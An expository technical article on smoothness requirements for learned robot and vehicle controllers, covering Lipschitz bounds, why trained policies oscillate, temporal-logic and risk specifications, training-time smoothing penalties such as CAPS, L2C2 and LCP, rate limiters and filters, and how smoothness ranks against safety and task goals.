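# Smoothness and Lipschitz Bounds as Safety Requirements for Learned Control Policies

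## What smoothness means for a learned controller, and why deployment needs it

A learned controller turns sensor readings into commands for a machine using a rule acquired through training rather than equations written by an engineer. This rule, called a policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation (joint angles, a measured position, features of a camera image) to an action (motor torques, a steering angle). A smoothness requirement limits how much the action may change from one moment to the next, or when the observation shifts slightly. Its most common mathematical form is a Lipschitz bound, which limits the ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Developers of drones, legged robots and driving systems impose such requirements because trained policies often emit commands that flip rapidly back and forth, which is harmless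 in a simulator but does considerable harm on hardware.

A controller acts many times a second. Each action moves the machine, which changes the next observation the policy receives. The policy and the machine together form a closed loop. Whether a robot falls over or hits someone depends on the closed loop, but a Lipschitz bound usually applies only to the policy.

Most such policies are trained by reinforcement learning. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) summarizes the standard terms. The machine, usually a simulated one, starts in a state s. The policy selects an action a, the machine moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a reward r. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from then on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected return.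 In the actor-critic methods common in robotics, a second network, the critic, estimates the value function Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Training then shifts the policy network, or actor, towards actions with higher estimated values.

### Lipschitz constants and the policy Jacobian

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

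for every pair of inputs. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, as *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines it, and any larger number is a Lipschitz bound. When the inequality has to hold over the whole input space, the constant is global. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, set beside it the local constant, which covers only pairs inside a stated neighbourhood.

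A policy's global Lipschitz constant can be much larger than its local constant in a given region. Suppose a steering policy responds with 20 units of action per metre of sideways error and saturates at ±1, so it reaches full lock 5 cm from the centre line. Its global constant is 20 per metre, but its local constant between 10 cm and 1 m is zero because the action there is stuck at the limit. Kwak and Hwang's objection to global constraints follows from this difference. A global constraint applies the same bound to every region, and a bound low enough for the calm regions can rule out the best action in the demanding ones.

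For a differentiable policy, the policy Jacobian contains the same information. It is the matrix of derivatives of each action component with respect to each observation component, and its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any small displacement. Along the straight line between two observations in a convex region, the action changes no faster than the norm at each point, so the total change is at most the largest norm in the region times the distance between the observations. The largest Jacobian norm over a convex region is therefore the Lipschitz constant there. Convexity is needed only to keep the line inside the region.

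A Lipschitz constant has units, so 20 per metre is the same as 0.2 per centimetre. If an observation mixes angles, speeds and distances, the constant also depends on how someone chooses to scale them. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Practitioners therefore work with bounds and estimates. An estimate from sampled points can be too low but never too high, because the samples may miss the steepest spot.

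### Temporal and spatial smoothness

Mysore and colleagues also distinguished temporal from spatial smoothness, a division that most later work follows. Temporal smoothness means that the action changes little from one time step to the next along the states the machine visits. Spatial smoothness means that the action changes little when the observation is slightly off in any direction, including directions in which the machine never moves. Because time steps have equal length, the temporal condition reduces in Kwak and Hwang's notation to a cap on the difference between consecutive actions.

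Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put both into one inequality. Let the observation o be the true state s plus a sensor error ε, and let J be the policy Jacobian. By the chain rule the action changes at the rate J(o) · (ds/dt + dε/dt), and splitting the sum gives

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J(o) · ds/dt‖ + ‖J(o)‖ · ‖dε/dt‖.

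The first term is the response to real motion, and it depends on the Jacobian only in the direction the state is moving. The second is the response to noise. We don't know the direction of the noise in advance, so this term has to use the Jacobian's full norm.

Suppose the steering policy above runs 50 times a second on a robot standing still near the centre line, and the position sensor's error alternates between +1 cm and −1 cm from one reading to the next. Each reading differs from the last by 2 cm, so the action changes by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, a fifth of its whole range, at every step, or 20 units a second. This equals the bound given by the inequality. The first term is zero because the robot is not moving, and the error changes by 2 cm every fiftieth of a second, or 1 metre per second, which multiplied by 20 gives 20 units a second. The command therefore changes as fast as it would if the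 robot were sliding sideways at walking pace with no sensor noise.

Cutting the gain to 5 per metre would shrink the swing to 0.1, but it would also shrink the response to a genuine 4 cm drift from 0.8 to 0.2. Nearly every attempt to make policies smoother involves the same trade-off. Ahn and colleagues point out that low spatial sensitivity would reduce both terms at once, because a Jacobian with a small norm is small in the direction of travel too. However, it would also damp the response in every direction, including useful ones.

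The example also shows how a simulator can mislead. Without sensor noise the same policy on the same stationary robot outputs a constant, and every measure of oscillation reads zero. The usual measure is the smoothness score that Mysore and colleagues introduced. It takes the frequency spectrum of the action signal and computes

Sm = (2 / (n · f_s)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ,

where Mᵢ and fᵢ are the amplitude and frequency of the i-th of n components and f_s is the sampling frequency. Fast components weigh more, so lower is smoother. Mysore and colleagues warn against comparing scores between different tasks. The score describes one recorded signal under one set of conditions, and it can miss a steep Jacobian that those conditions never excited.

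### Why trained policies oscillate

The simplest reason a learned controller can lack smoothness is that the standard training objective has no term for it. Mysore and colleagues illustrated this with a one-dimensional toy task. The agent observes the gap between a value and its target, and its action is added directly to the value, so the ideal action equals the gap. The task has no noise and almost no dynamics. The agents still learned to act almost like a two-valued switch, pushing hard one way or the other and oscillating around the target.

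Switching between extreme actions is sometimes optimal. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) traces this behaviour to a classical result of optimal control. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, lies between −1 and 1, and is not penalised, then the quantity to maximise at each instant is also linear in the action. A linear function on an interval has its maximum at an end, so the optimal controller jumps between −1 and +1, which control engineers call bang-bang control. If the objective penalises the square of the action, intermediate values generally become optimal. Seyde and colleagues then replaced the usual continuous action distribution with one that could pick only the two extremes, and on most of the simulated benchmarks they tried, the restricted agents did about as well as the ordinary ones. On several tasks, agents free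 to choose any value drifted to the extremes anyway. Part of the oscillation is therefore a correct solution to an objective that doesn't penalise action, but this can't explain all of it, because in the toy task the ideal rule was a straight line and the agents failed to learn it.

A second group of explanations looks at the critic. Shamass (2026), in *ZAPS-DA*, argues that a vehicle's inertia averages out rapid commands, so that a jittery steering signal and a steady one with the same mean lead to almost the same next state. The critic then gives both almost the same value, and training supplies no push towards the steady one. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its experiments, in two driving simulators, test his remedy more directly than his diagnosis. The diagnosis does fit a cleaner mathematical result, though. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient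 Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, asked how the best action according to the critic moves when the state moves. Differentiating the condition that Q is at a maximum in a, they found

J = −[∇²ₐₐQ]⁻¹ · ∇²ₛₐQ.

The first factor is the inverse of the curvature at the peak, and the second measures how fast the uphill direction changes with the state. If the curvature is at least μ and the second factor has norm at most M, the policy that follows the peak has a Lipschitz constant of at most M/μ.

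A flat critic can therefore produce a steep policy. For example, Q(s, a) = 0.01·s·a − 0.00025·a² changes little over ordinary ranges of s and a, but for a given s it is maximized at a = 20s, which is the gain of 20 from the steering example. The ratio M/μ is 0.01/0.0005 = 20.

The bound requires the critic to have a proper peak with curvature μ, but Lee and colleagues found that critics trained without special measures met the curvature condition in only 14 to 47 per cent of the states visited. They therefore present the bound as motivation for their method, not as a general guarantee. The peak must also lie strictly inside the allowed range of actions. Lee and colleagues say that typical policies rarely choose actions at the edge of that range. This is hard to reconcile with what Seyde and colleagues recorded, although the two groups used different algorithms and largely different tasks.

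The remaining causes are noise and error in the networks themselves. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) lists two likely causes, the complexity of deep networks with high-dimensional inputs and the randomness from partial observation and sampling. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) blamed the high Lipschitz constant of the actor network. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) named observation noise and a non-smooth policy, the two factors multiplied together in the noise term of the inequality above. Kobayashi and Yamanaka describe how these causes combine: errors in the estimated value function push the policy towards extreme outputs, and sensor noise on a real robot then turns those outputs into jitter.

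### What oscillation costs

The first problems on hardware are heat and wasted energy. A motor that reverses its effort many times a second draws current without producing useful motion. Mysore and colleagues saw this on a racing-style quadrotor drone, with flight controllers trained by an earlier pipeline called Neuroflight. The controllers tracked the pilot's commands decently in simulation, but on the drone, high-frequency oscillation overheated the motors or made the craft unflyable, and the extra power draw shortened the flights that did succeed. Only a handful of the trained agents were fit to fly.

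Wear is the problem that papers mention most often. Ko, Goo and Hong (2026), in *DAMPER*, list actuator wear and wasted energy, and Lee and colleagues add fatigue from vibration. Both groups take these points from earlier engineering work, and neither set out to measure gearbox wear. There is little doubt about the mechanism. Every reversal takes up the slack in the gear train and loads the other side of the teeth.

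Vibration also helps explain why policies fail outside the simulator. A simulated robot usually has rigid links and ideal joints, whereas a real frame flexes and resonates at certain frequencies. The command in the steering example completes a cycle every two steps, or 25 times a second, so it will shake any part of the structure that resonates near 25 Hz. The sensors pick up the shaking, and the policy responds to that as well. Ko and colleagues describe rapid control changes amplifying dynamics missing from the model.

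In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) call smooth motion a safety- and hardware-critical requirement for walking humanoids. They also observe that one limit for the whole body would be wrong, because the legs have to react quickly to uneven ground while the upper body has to stay steady to carry a load or a camera. Training for the task alone does not produce smooth motion. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a humanoid controller trained only to track reference motions put more high-frequency energy into its actions than a comparison controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. This comparison covers only the command signal, so it does not show how many of the clips would have ended in damage.

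### Requirements on what the machine does

A smooth command can still steer a robot into a wall, so deployment usually adds requirements on the robot's behaviour, several of which have their own formal languages.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events. Its formulas join statements that are true or false at each moment, using "and", "or" and "not" and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never be in the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. LTL does not measure elapsed time, so "eventually" sets no deadline.

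In signal temporal logic (STL), a requirement can combine measured quantities with time limits, as in "for the next 10 seconds stay at least 0.5 m from the wall, and within 8 seconds come within 0.1 m of the charger". Besides a yes or no, STL gives a robustness degree, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. If the robot's closest distance to the wall during those 10 seconds was 0.62 m, the first part has a margin of 0.12 m. If it got to within 0.07 m of the charger in time, the second part has a margin of 0.03 m. "And" takes the smaller margin, so the whole formula has a robustness of 0.03 m. A negative value would mean that the trajectory violates the formula.

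When outcomes depend partly on chance, a requirement can instead limit the probability of a violation, for instance to one collision in a thousand trips. This is called a chance constraint, and it does not account for how severe the violations are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because it is the average loss over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. If a robot docks a hundred times and its five worst misses are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 cm, the CVaR at 5 per cent is their average, 4 cm. If the worst miss were 26 cm instead of 6 cm, the CVaR would double to 8 cm, but the number of misses above 1.5 cm would stay the same.

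Individual fairness requires systems that make decisions about people to treat people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the task. For example, two loan applicants with nearly the same income, debts and payment history should get nearly the same interest rate. This is the same Lipschitz inequality with a distance between people in place of a distance between sensor readings, and someone has to decide what counts as a small distance between people.

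### Which object is smooth

Researchers use "smooth" for at least six different things.

| What is smooth | As what varies | A typical statement |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The observation | A shift of 1 cm moves the action by at most 0.2 |
| Action sequence | Time | The command changes by at most 0.05 per step |
| Value function | State or action | Neighbouring states have nearly the same expected return |
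| Environment | State or action | Similar situations lead to similar next states and rewards |
| Approximated logic formula | The trajectory | The robustness score has a derivative everywhere |
| Training loss | The network's weights | A small update changes the gradient only a little |

Ahn and colleagues use "action smoothness" for the generated sequence and treat temporal and spatial smoothness as properties of the policy. The distinction matters because the stationary robot without noise produces a constant action sequence even though its policy has a gain of 20. Limiting how fast actions change over time does not rule out oscillation either. In the steering example, a cap of 20 units a second would let the oscillation continue indefinitely. *Hamilton-Jacobi Deep Q-Learning for Deterministic Continuous-Time Systems with Lipschitz Continuous Controls* (2020) studies actions with such a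 limit and notes that they can swing back and forth at the maximum permitted rate, so the method adds a further smoothing step.

Smoothness carries over between policies and value functions only under certain conditions. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), a smooth policy in a smooth environment has a smooth value function. Conversely, a smooth Q-function yields a smooth policy if the policy chooses actions by softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probability. A policy that always takes the best action is not guaranteed to be smooth, as the nearly flat critic with the gain of 20 shows.

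For logic formulas, smoothness is a convenience for optimisation. The exact robustness degree uses minima and maxima, which have corners, so developers often replace them with rounded versions that work better with gradient methods. The rounding can change whether a trajectory passes. Suppose the robot is 5 cm too far from the charger at each of two readings. The exact maximum is −0.05, so the requirement fails, but a common rounded maximum, (1/k)·log Σ exp(k·xᵢ) with k = 10, gives about +0.019, which counts as success. The policy that produced the trajectory may be smooth or jagged whichever version is used.

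The last usage is the easiest to misread because it appears in theorems in papers about smooth control. Ko and colleagues prove that each sufficiently small step of their training method lowers the main loss, assuming the loss is "smooth", meaning that its gradient with respect to the weights is Lipschitz. This assumption concerns how training behaves as the weights change. For a policy with one weight, a = w·o, fitted by squared error to a target action, the loss is equally smooth in w whether w is 0.2 or 20, but w determines how strongly the controller reacts to a centimetre of sensor noise.

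## How a smoothness requirement is written and imposed

A requirement that a steering command be "smooth" can be tested only if it specifies the quantity it limits, the norm and units used to measure it, the region of states where it applies, the time step or averaging window, and the limit itself. It must also specify whether the limit has to hold always, with a stated probability, or only on average. Changing any one of these can change which controllers pass.

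### What a complete requirement contains

The limits that Panchal and colleagues set for their humanoid contain most of these elements. Commands to the shoulders, elbows and wrists may change by at most 5 radians per second, and commands to the hips, knees, ankles and waist by at most 20. Joint acceleration may reach 20 rad/s² in the upper body and 600 rad/s² in the lower. These limits apply at every time step. To choose them, the team recorded how an ordinary walking policy moved. They set the lower-body limits near the observed range and the upper-body limits towards the bottom of it, because arm motion beyond the little needed for balance was mostly oscillation. Limits chosen this way describe good walking on that robot and can't be used to infer what its gearboxes can withstand.

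The choice of norm matters when an action has several components. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, trained walking policies for several humanoids, including one with 19 controlled joints. If each joint's command may change by 0.2 per step, the Euclidean norm of the total change can reach 0.2 × √19, or about 0.87. A limit of 0.2 on the Euclidean norm is therefore much stricter than a limit of 0.2 on each joint. Rescaling the observations also changes the units of the bound. Chen and colleagues follow the common practice of rescaling every observation by its running mean and standard deviation before the network receives it. A Lipschitz bound on such a network is expressed per standard deviation of the training data, so it must be converted before it can be compared with a sensor's error in centimetres.

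UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, including systems that keep a car in its lane or change lanes automatically, already contains a smoothness rule. The Australian Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), a national copy, places the regulation under a 1958 Geneva agreement on the mutual recognition of vehicle approvals. The rule limits lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, usually to a half-second moving average of at most 5 m/s³. Law Insider, a database of legal wording, reproduces this clause without naming the regulation or the series of amendments it comes from. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists changes to the regulation up to 2023, so a manufacturer should confirm the figure against the text now in force.

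Because the rule averages jerk over half a second, it is much looser than a limit on jerk at each instant. The average equals the change in acceleration over the window divided by 0.5 s, so the rule allows acceleration to differ by up to 2.5 m/s² between two moments half a second apart and doesn't limit how it varies in between. If a car's lateral acceleration flipped between +1 and −1 m/s² every fiftieth of a second, the jerk from one reading to the next would be 2/0.02 = 100 m/s³. The half-second average would never exceed 2/0.5 = 4 m/s³, so the car would pass. A car's mass prevents most shaking that fast, so the window probably does little harm on the road, but the same rule applied to a robot's wrist would allow the kind of oscillation that damages it.

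A jerk limit also needs a measurement rule, because differentiating a noisy acceleration signal magnifies the noise. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments published in 2020 and 2021 introduced a minimum sampling rate of 100 Hz for dynamic tests and specified which filters to use for lateral acceleration and where on the vehicle to measure it.

### From a hardware limit to a Lipschitz bound

Suppose an actuator can follow a command that changes by at most 10 units a second, and the policy acts 50 times a second. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the command may change by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per step. To turn this into a Lipschitz bound, the developer also has to know how far the observation can move in one step. Say it is 0.05 m: 0.03 m of real motion, at 1.5 m/s, and 0.02 m from a sensor error that swings from one extreme to the other. A policy with Lipschitz constant L then changes its action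 by at most 0.05L per step, which gives

0.05 · L ≤ 0.2, and so L ≤ 4 per metre.

The steering policy in the earlier example has a gain of 20, five times this limit. A gain of 4 would cut the swing caused by noise from 0.4 to 0.08 per step.

A bound that ignores the noise is too loose. Real motion alone would allow L = 0.2/0.03, or about 6.7. Once noise is added, a policy with that L could change its action by 0.33 in a step, two thirds over the limit.

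Running the controller faster does not help either. At 100 Hz, the command may change by only 0.1 per step. Real motion per step also halves, to 0.015 m, but the sensor error can still change by 0.02 m between readings. The observation can therefore change by 0.035 m per step, so L must fall to about 2.9.

The derived condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a steeper policy may still respect the rate limit if the observation never moves that far in the regions where the policy is steep. However, the condition fails if the observation can jump, as some inputs do in practice. Chen and colleagues feed their policies a steering command that is redrawn every 150 steps during training, with a forward speed between 0 and 0.8 m/s. If the commanded speed jumps by 0.8 m/s, a bound of 4 in matching units allows the action to jump by 3.2.

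Their policies, like many others, also receive the previous action as an input. If the last action changed by 0.2, that alone moves the observation by 0.2, and a bound of 4 allows the next action to change by up to 0.8. A developer who wants the rate limit to follow from the Lipschitz bound has to treat such inputs separately, by using a much smaller gain on the previous action and ramping the steering command.

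The numerical bound can also come from physical quantities other than a rate limit. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, for instance, derives a limit on the policy Jacobian from the maximum stiffness the task allows.

### One requirement in four forms

Let Δa be the size of the change in action from one step to the next, and d the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle. In STL, G₀₋₆₀ means "always, from 0 to 60 seconds". A smoothness requirement on the steering command can take any of these forms.

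| Form | Written out | Behaviour it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per step | Δa ≤ 0.2 at every step | A gain of 20, if the observation moves at most 1 cm per step |
| STL formula | G₀₋₆₀ (d ≥ 0.5 ⇒ Δa ≤ 0.2) | Any swerve when an obstacle is closer than 0.5 m |
| Lipschitz bound | ‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ 4 · ‖o₁ − o₂‖ for all o₁, o₂ in the region | A jump of 0.8, if the observation jumps by 20 cm |
| Average penalty | Maximise return − λ · (average of Δa²) | A rare jump across the whole range |

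The cap limits only how the command changes in operation, so a very sensitive policy can satisfy it as long as no input triggers that sensitivity. The same policy violates the Lipschitz bound, even if the machine has never shown a problem. Conversely, a policy with a gain of 4 per metre can satisfy a Lipschitz bound that allows that gain and still break the cap, because a sudden 20 cm correction to the position estimate can change the command by 0.8 at once.

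STL adds conditions and deadlines. The condition in the table's formula permits an emergency swerve that the cap would forbid, as would the Lipschitz bound if the observation moved only slightly. Without the condition, the formula would apply the cap for one minute only. STL also yields a margin, called the robustness degree. If the largest change while the obstacle was at least 0.5 m away was 0.15, the smoothness part has a robustness degree of 0.05.

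Unlike the other requirements, the average penalty sets no limit. Over a thousand steps, one controller might hold its command still except for a single jump from −1 to +1, which gives an average squared change of 2²/1000 = 0.004. Another might change its command by 0.2 at every step, which gives an average of 0.04. By this measure the first controller is ten times smoother, even though only the first breaks the cap.

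### Penalties during training

Most smoothing methods act during training. They make the trained network tend to be smooth, but they don't prevent it from exceeding a limit after deployment.

The most common method subtracts a penalty from the reward. One of the baselines that Panchal and colleagues tested uses the size of the action change, so the agent receives

r′ = r − w · ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖.

Other versions penalise joint velocity, acceleration or energy. With w = 0.5, a jump of 0.4 reduces the reward by 0.2, so the agent will learn to make the jump whenever doing so increases the other reward terms by more than 0.2. Panchal and colleagues object that such weights have no physical units and that the trade-off changes with the terrain, because on harder ground the tracking rewards dominate and smoothness gets worse. Chen and colleagues object that the penalty is part of the simulated environment,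 so training cannot differentiate it with respect to the network's weights and has to estimate its effect from samples.

Mysore and colleagues avoided this by putting the penalty on the network itself. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖,

where J is the ordinary training objective and s̄_t is a random point drawn from a normal distribution around s_t. The λ_T term penalises a lack of temporal smoothness and the λ_S term a lack of spatial smoothness. The developer sets the width of the distribution from the expected sensor noise. Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal term to be enough in a well-modelled environment and the spatial term to matter when the policy moved to real hardware. In the CAPS experiments, according to *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control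 with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the temporal term had much more influence on how smooth the actions were.

Neither CAPS term divides the change in action by the distance between the states, so neither measures a Lipschitz constant directly. Kobayashi (2022) criticises CAPS in *L2C2* because it penalises a given change in action equally whether the states are close together or far apart. The temporal term also links each state on a trajectory to the next, and in the extreme case it pulls the whole policy towards a single constant action.

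His alternative begins with a true local Lipschitz constraint. In every neighbourhood U_s of a state s,

sup ‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ / ‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ K_s, for s₁ and s₂ in U_s,

where "sup" means the largest value over all pairs, and a suitable distance between action distributions replaces the plain norm when the policy is random. Each region could have its own K_s. Nobody can solve this problem as written. Even setting aside the NP-hard computation of the constant, searching for the worst pair by sampling costs too much, and choosing K_s for every state in advance would require knowing the answer.

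Kobayashi therefore relaxed it twice. He first replaced the largest ratio with the average ratio between s and random points in its neighbourhood. He then replaced the limit with a fixed-weight penalty, which removes K_s from the formula. He argues that K_s is still present implicitly, because the task's own loss outweighs the penalty where the task strongly favours a quick change in the policy, and the penalty outweighs the task's loss elsewhere.

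The neighbourhood comes from the machine's own motion. If s′ is the state after s, L2C2 draws test points

s̃ = s + (s′ − s) · u,

with a separate random u between −1 and 1 for each component. Suppose a robot moves from 0.10 m and 0.5 m/s to 0.11 m and 0.4 m/s. The test points then fill a box from 0.09 to 0.11 m and from 0.4 to 0.6 m/s. This saves the developer from choosing a width for each sensor, but it has a consequence for standing still. In a simulator without sensor noise, s′ equals s for a stationary robot, the box shrinks to a point, and the penalty does nothing about a steep policy there. Kobayashi added noise to the observations in all his simulations, which keeps the box open.

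Kwak and Hwang object that CAPS and L2C2 both use invented neighbouring states that the machine may never reach. In their method, ASAP, two states count as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. The network learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and training penalises the gap between the prediction and the action it then takes. Kwak and Hwang prove that similar states lie within 2Kσ of each other, where σ bounds the random disturbance in the environment and K is the sensitivity of the next state to that disturbance. With no disturbance this distance is zero, so the amount of spatial smoothing depends on how much randomness the simulator contains, a dependence like that of L2C2.

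ASAP also changes the temporal penalty, using a term from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*. It is the square of

(a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}) / (tanh(a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}) + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant. The numerator is the change in the change. A command that rises by 0.1 at every step costs nothing, whereas CAPS would penalise it throughout. If the command moves away and comes straight back, a_{t+1} equals a_{t−1}, the denominator shrinks to ε, and the penalty becomes very large. The term therefore falls hardest on back-and-forth oscillation and allows steady turns, including steep ones that would break a cap on Δa.

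### The gradient penalty of Lipschitz-constrained policies

Chen and colleagues took a different route to a similar place. Their Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP) also begin with a hard limit, this time on a gradient. The policy in their setting is random: π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. They require that

max over s and a of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ≤ K².

As finding the maximum over all states is intractable, they replace it by the average over states and actions collected during training. Then they turn the limit into a penalty with a weight chosen by hand, and K, now a constant in the objective, no longer affects the result. What remains is

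maximise J(π) − λ · E[‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²].

This takes a few lines of code and doesn't require generating neighbouring states, because automatic differentiation supplies the gradient at each visited state. Chen and colleagues used a weight of λ = 0.002 for their main results and warn that too large a weight can hinder learning. Humanoid researchers still use the method. For example, *DAMP* (2026) adds the same term to the training of a walking controller.

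The penalty does not measure the Lipschitz constant of the commands, as a one-dimensional calculation shows. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ. Then ∇ₛ log π equals (a − μ)/σ² times the slope of μ, and averaging its square over actions gives

(slope of μ)² / σ².

A policy with a slope of 4 and σ = 0.2 has a penalty of 16/0.04 = 400. One with a slope of 8 and σ = 0.4 has the same penalty, 64/0.16 = 400, although its mean action is twice as sensitive. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the policy either smoother or more random, but developers usually switch off the randomness at deployment and send the mean. With the same normal distribution, any policy that reacts to its observation would break the original limit, because (a − μ) has no largest value.

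An average limits how many individual states can have a large Jacobian norm. If the squared norm of the policy Jacobian averages 1 over the training states, then by Markov's inequality at most one sixteenth of those states can have a norm of 4 or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. This limit applies only to the states sampled in training, so it doesn't cover the unsampled states that a robot soon reaches after slipping on ice.

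### Limits on physical quantities during training

Panchal and colleagues wanted to keep the limits themselves in the training problem, in radians per second and similar units. Their algorithm, DeCap, ends a training episode early with a probability that depends on how close each quantity is to its limit. Let c be the quantity divided by its limit. Below c = 0.7 the probability is zero. Between 0.7 and 1 it is

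p_max · (1 − (1 − u)^κ), where u = (c − 0.7)/0.3,

and beyond the limit it grows from p_max towards 1 as the violation gets worse. For the upper body p_max is 0.5, and the main experiments use κ = 2. If the arm command changes at 4.25 rad/s against a limit of 5, then c is 0.85, u is 0.5, and the probability of ending the episode at that step is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. An agent whose episode ends loses all later reward, so it learns to keep away from the limit before reaching it.

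In practice, the algorithm multiplies future rewards by the probability that the episode has not been stopped, which on average has the same effect as stopping episodes at random. This ties the penalty to a quantity that an engineer can check, and the developer no longer has to guess how many points of reward to deduct for a jerk. But training still weighs lost reward against gained reward, so the policy only tends to stay within the limit, and nothing in the deployed network holds the arm below 5 rad/s.

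### Limits built into the controller

To guarantee smoothness, the limit has to be part of the controller that runs on the machine. One option is to bound the network's layers. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) does this instead of using the gradient penalty. Another option is to process the network's output before it reaches the motors.

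A rate limiter does this most directly. If a_t is the action the policy requests and y_t the command the motor receives, then

y_t = y_{t−1} + clip(a_t − y_{t−1}, −0.2, 0.2),

where "clip" cuts off anything outside the two limits. The command can never change by more than 0.2 per step, whatever the network does and whatever state the machine is in. No training method gives as firm an assurance about Δa. Slow commands pass through unchanged, but a full reversal from −1 to +1 now takes ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at 50 Hz.

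A low-pass filter mixes each new action with the previous command:

y_t = α · a_t + (1 − α) · y_{t−1}.

If actions and the initial command lie between −1 and 1, the command changes by at most 2α per step, so setting α = 0.1 guarantees the same cap of 0.2. The filter also suppresses oscillation much more strongly than the rate limiter. An action that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 changes by exactly 0.2 per step, so the rate limiter passes it unchanged, but the filter reduces it to about a twentieth of its size.

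The filter also delays every command, including those that change slowly. When the requested action rises steadily, the filtered command trails it by (1 − α)/α steps. For α = 0.1 that is nine steps, or 0.18 seconds. A robot sliding sideways at 1.5 m/s covers 27 cm in that time. After a sudden change in the requested action, the same filter needs 22 steps to complete 90 per cent of the change.

Both devices alter the closed loop. A policy trained without the filter has not learned to account for the delay it adds, so when the machine responds late, the policy may push harder and then overshoot. Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently with neural-network controllers, which was one reason they addressed smoothness during training instead. Including the filter in the simulator lets the policy adapt to the delay, but Chen and colleagues observe that filters often dampen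 exploration during training, because they also smooth out the random variations through which the agent discovers better actions. The guarantee covers only the command, and a rate limiter may prevent a fast turn that would have avoided a collision.

### How smoothness ranks against other requirements

A controller with several requirements needs a ranking of them for cases where they conflict. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving task with seven requirements. The car must not hit the walls and must finish a lap in time. It should also keep to the centre of the track, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer at comfortable angles and send smooth commands. The paper's method, HPRS, ranks safety (no collision) first, then the target (the lap), then comfort (everything else, including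 smoothness).

HPRS gives each requirement a score between 0 and 1 in the current state. Safety scores are all or nothing, while target and comfort scores vary continuously. It then adds the scores, after multiplying each by the scores of all the requirements that rank above it. With one requirement of each kind, the total is

Ψ = safety + safety · target + safety · target · comfort.

Smoothness adds more to Ψ as the car approaches its target. If a car is 40 per cent of the way round the lap without a collision, and its command is fairly smooth and scores 0.8, then Ψ = 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.72. If the command is jerky and scores 0.3, Ψ is 1.52. At 10 per cent of the lap, the same difference in smoothness changes Ψ by only 0.05, and after a collision it has no effect.

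During training, the agent receives a basic reward for reaching the target plus the change in Ψ, that is, R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), rather than Ψ itself. Berducci and colleagues prove that, for episodes without discounting, a policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, because the changes summed over an episode cancel except for the last value minus the first. This keeps the agent from sacrificing the lap for comfort, but two drives with the same start and finish collect the same total from the shaping, however jerky one of them was. The shaping influences what the agent tries while learning but does not make smoothness a condition of success. The method's logic likewise always counts a comfort requirement as satisfied.

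*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the work, reports that comfort requirements helped where they agreed with the safety and target requirements, and that the trained policies ignored them where they conflicted. For evaluation, the 2021 paper uses a separate score that gives 1 point for safety, ½ for reaching the target, and up to ¼ for the share of time in which comfort holds. A safe lap with no comfort scores 1.5, while a drive that avoids the walls and is always comfortable but never finishes scores 1.25, so smoothness cannot make up for failing the task.

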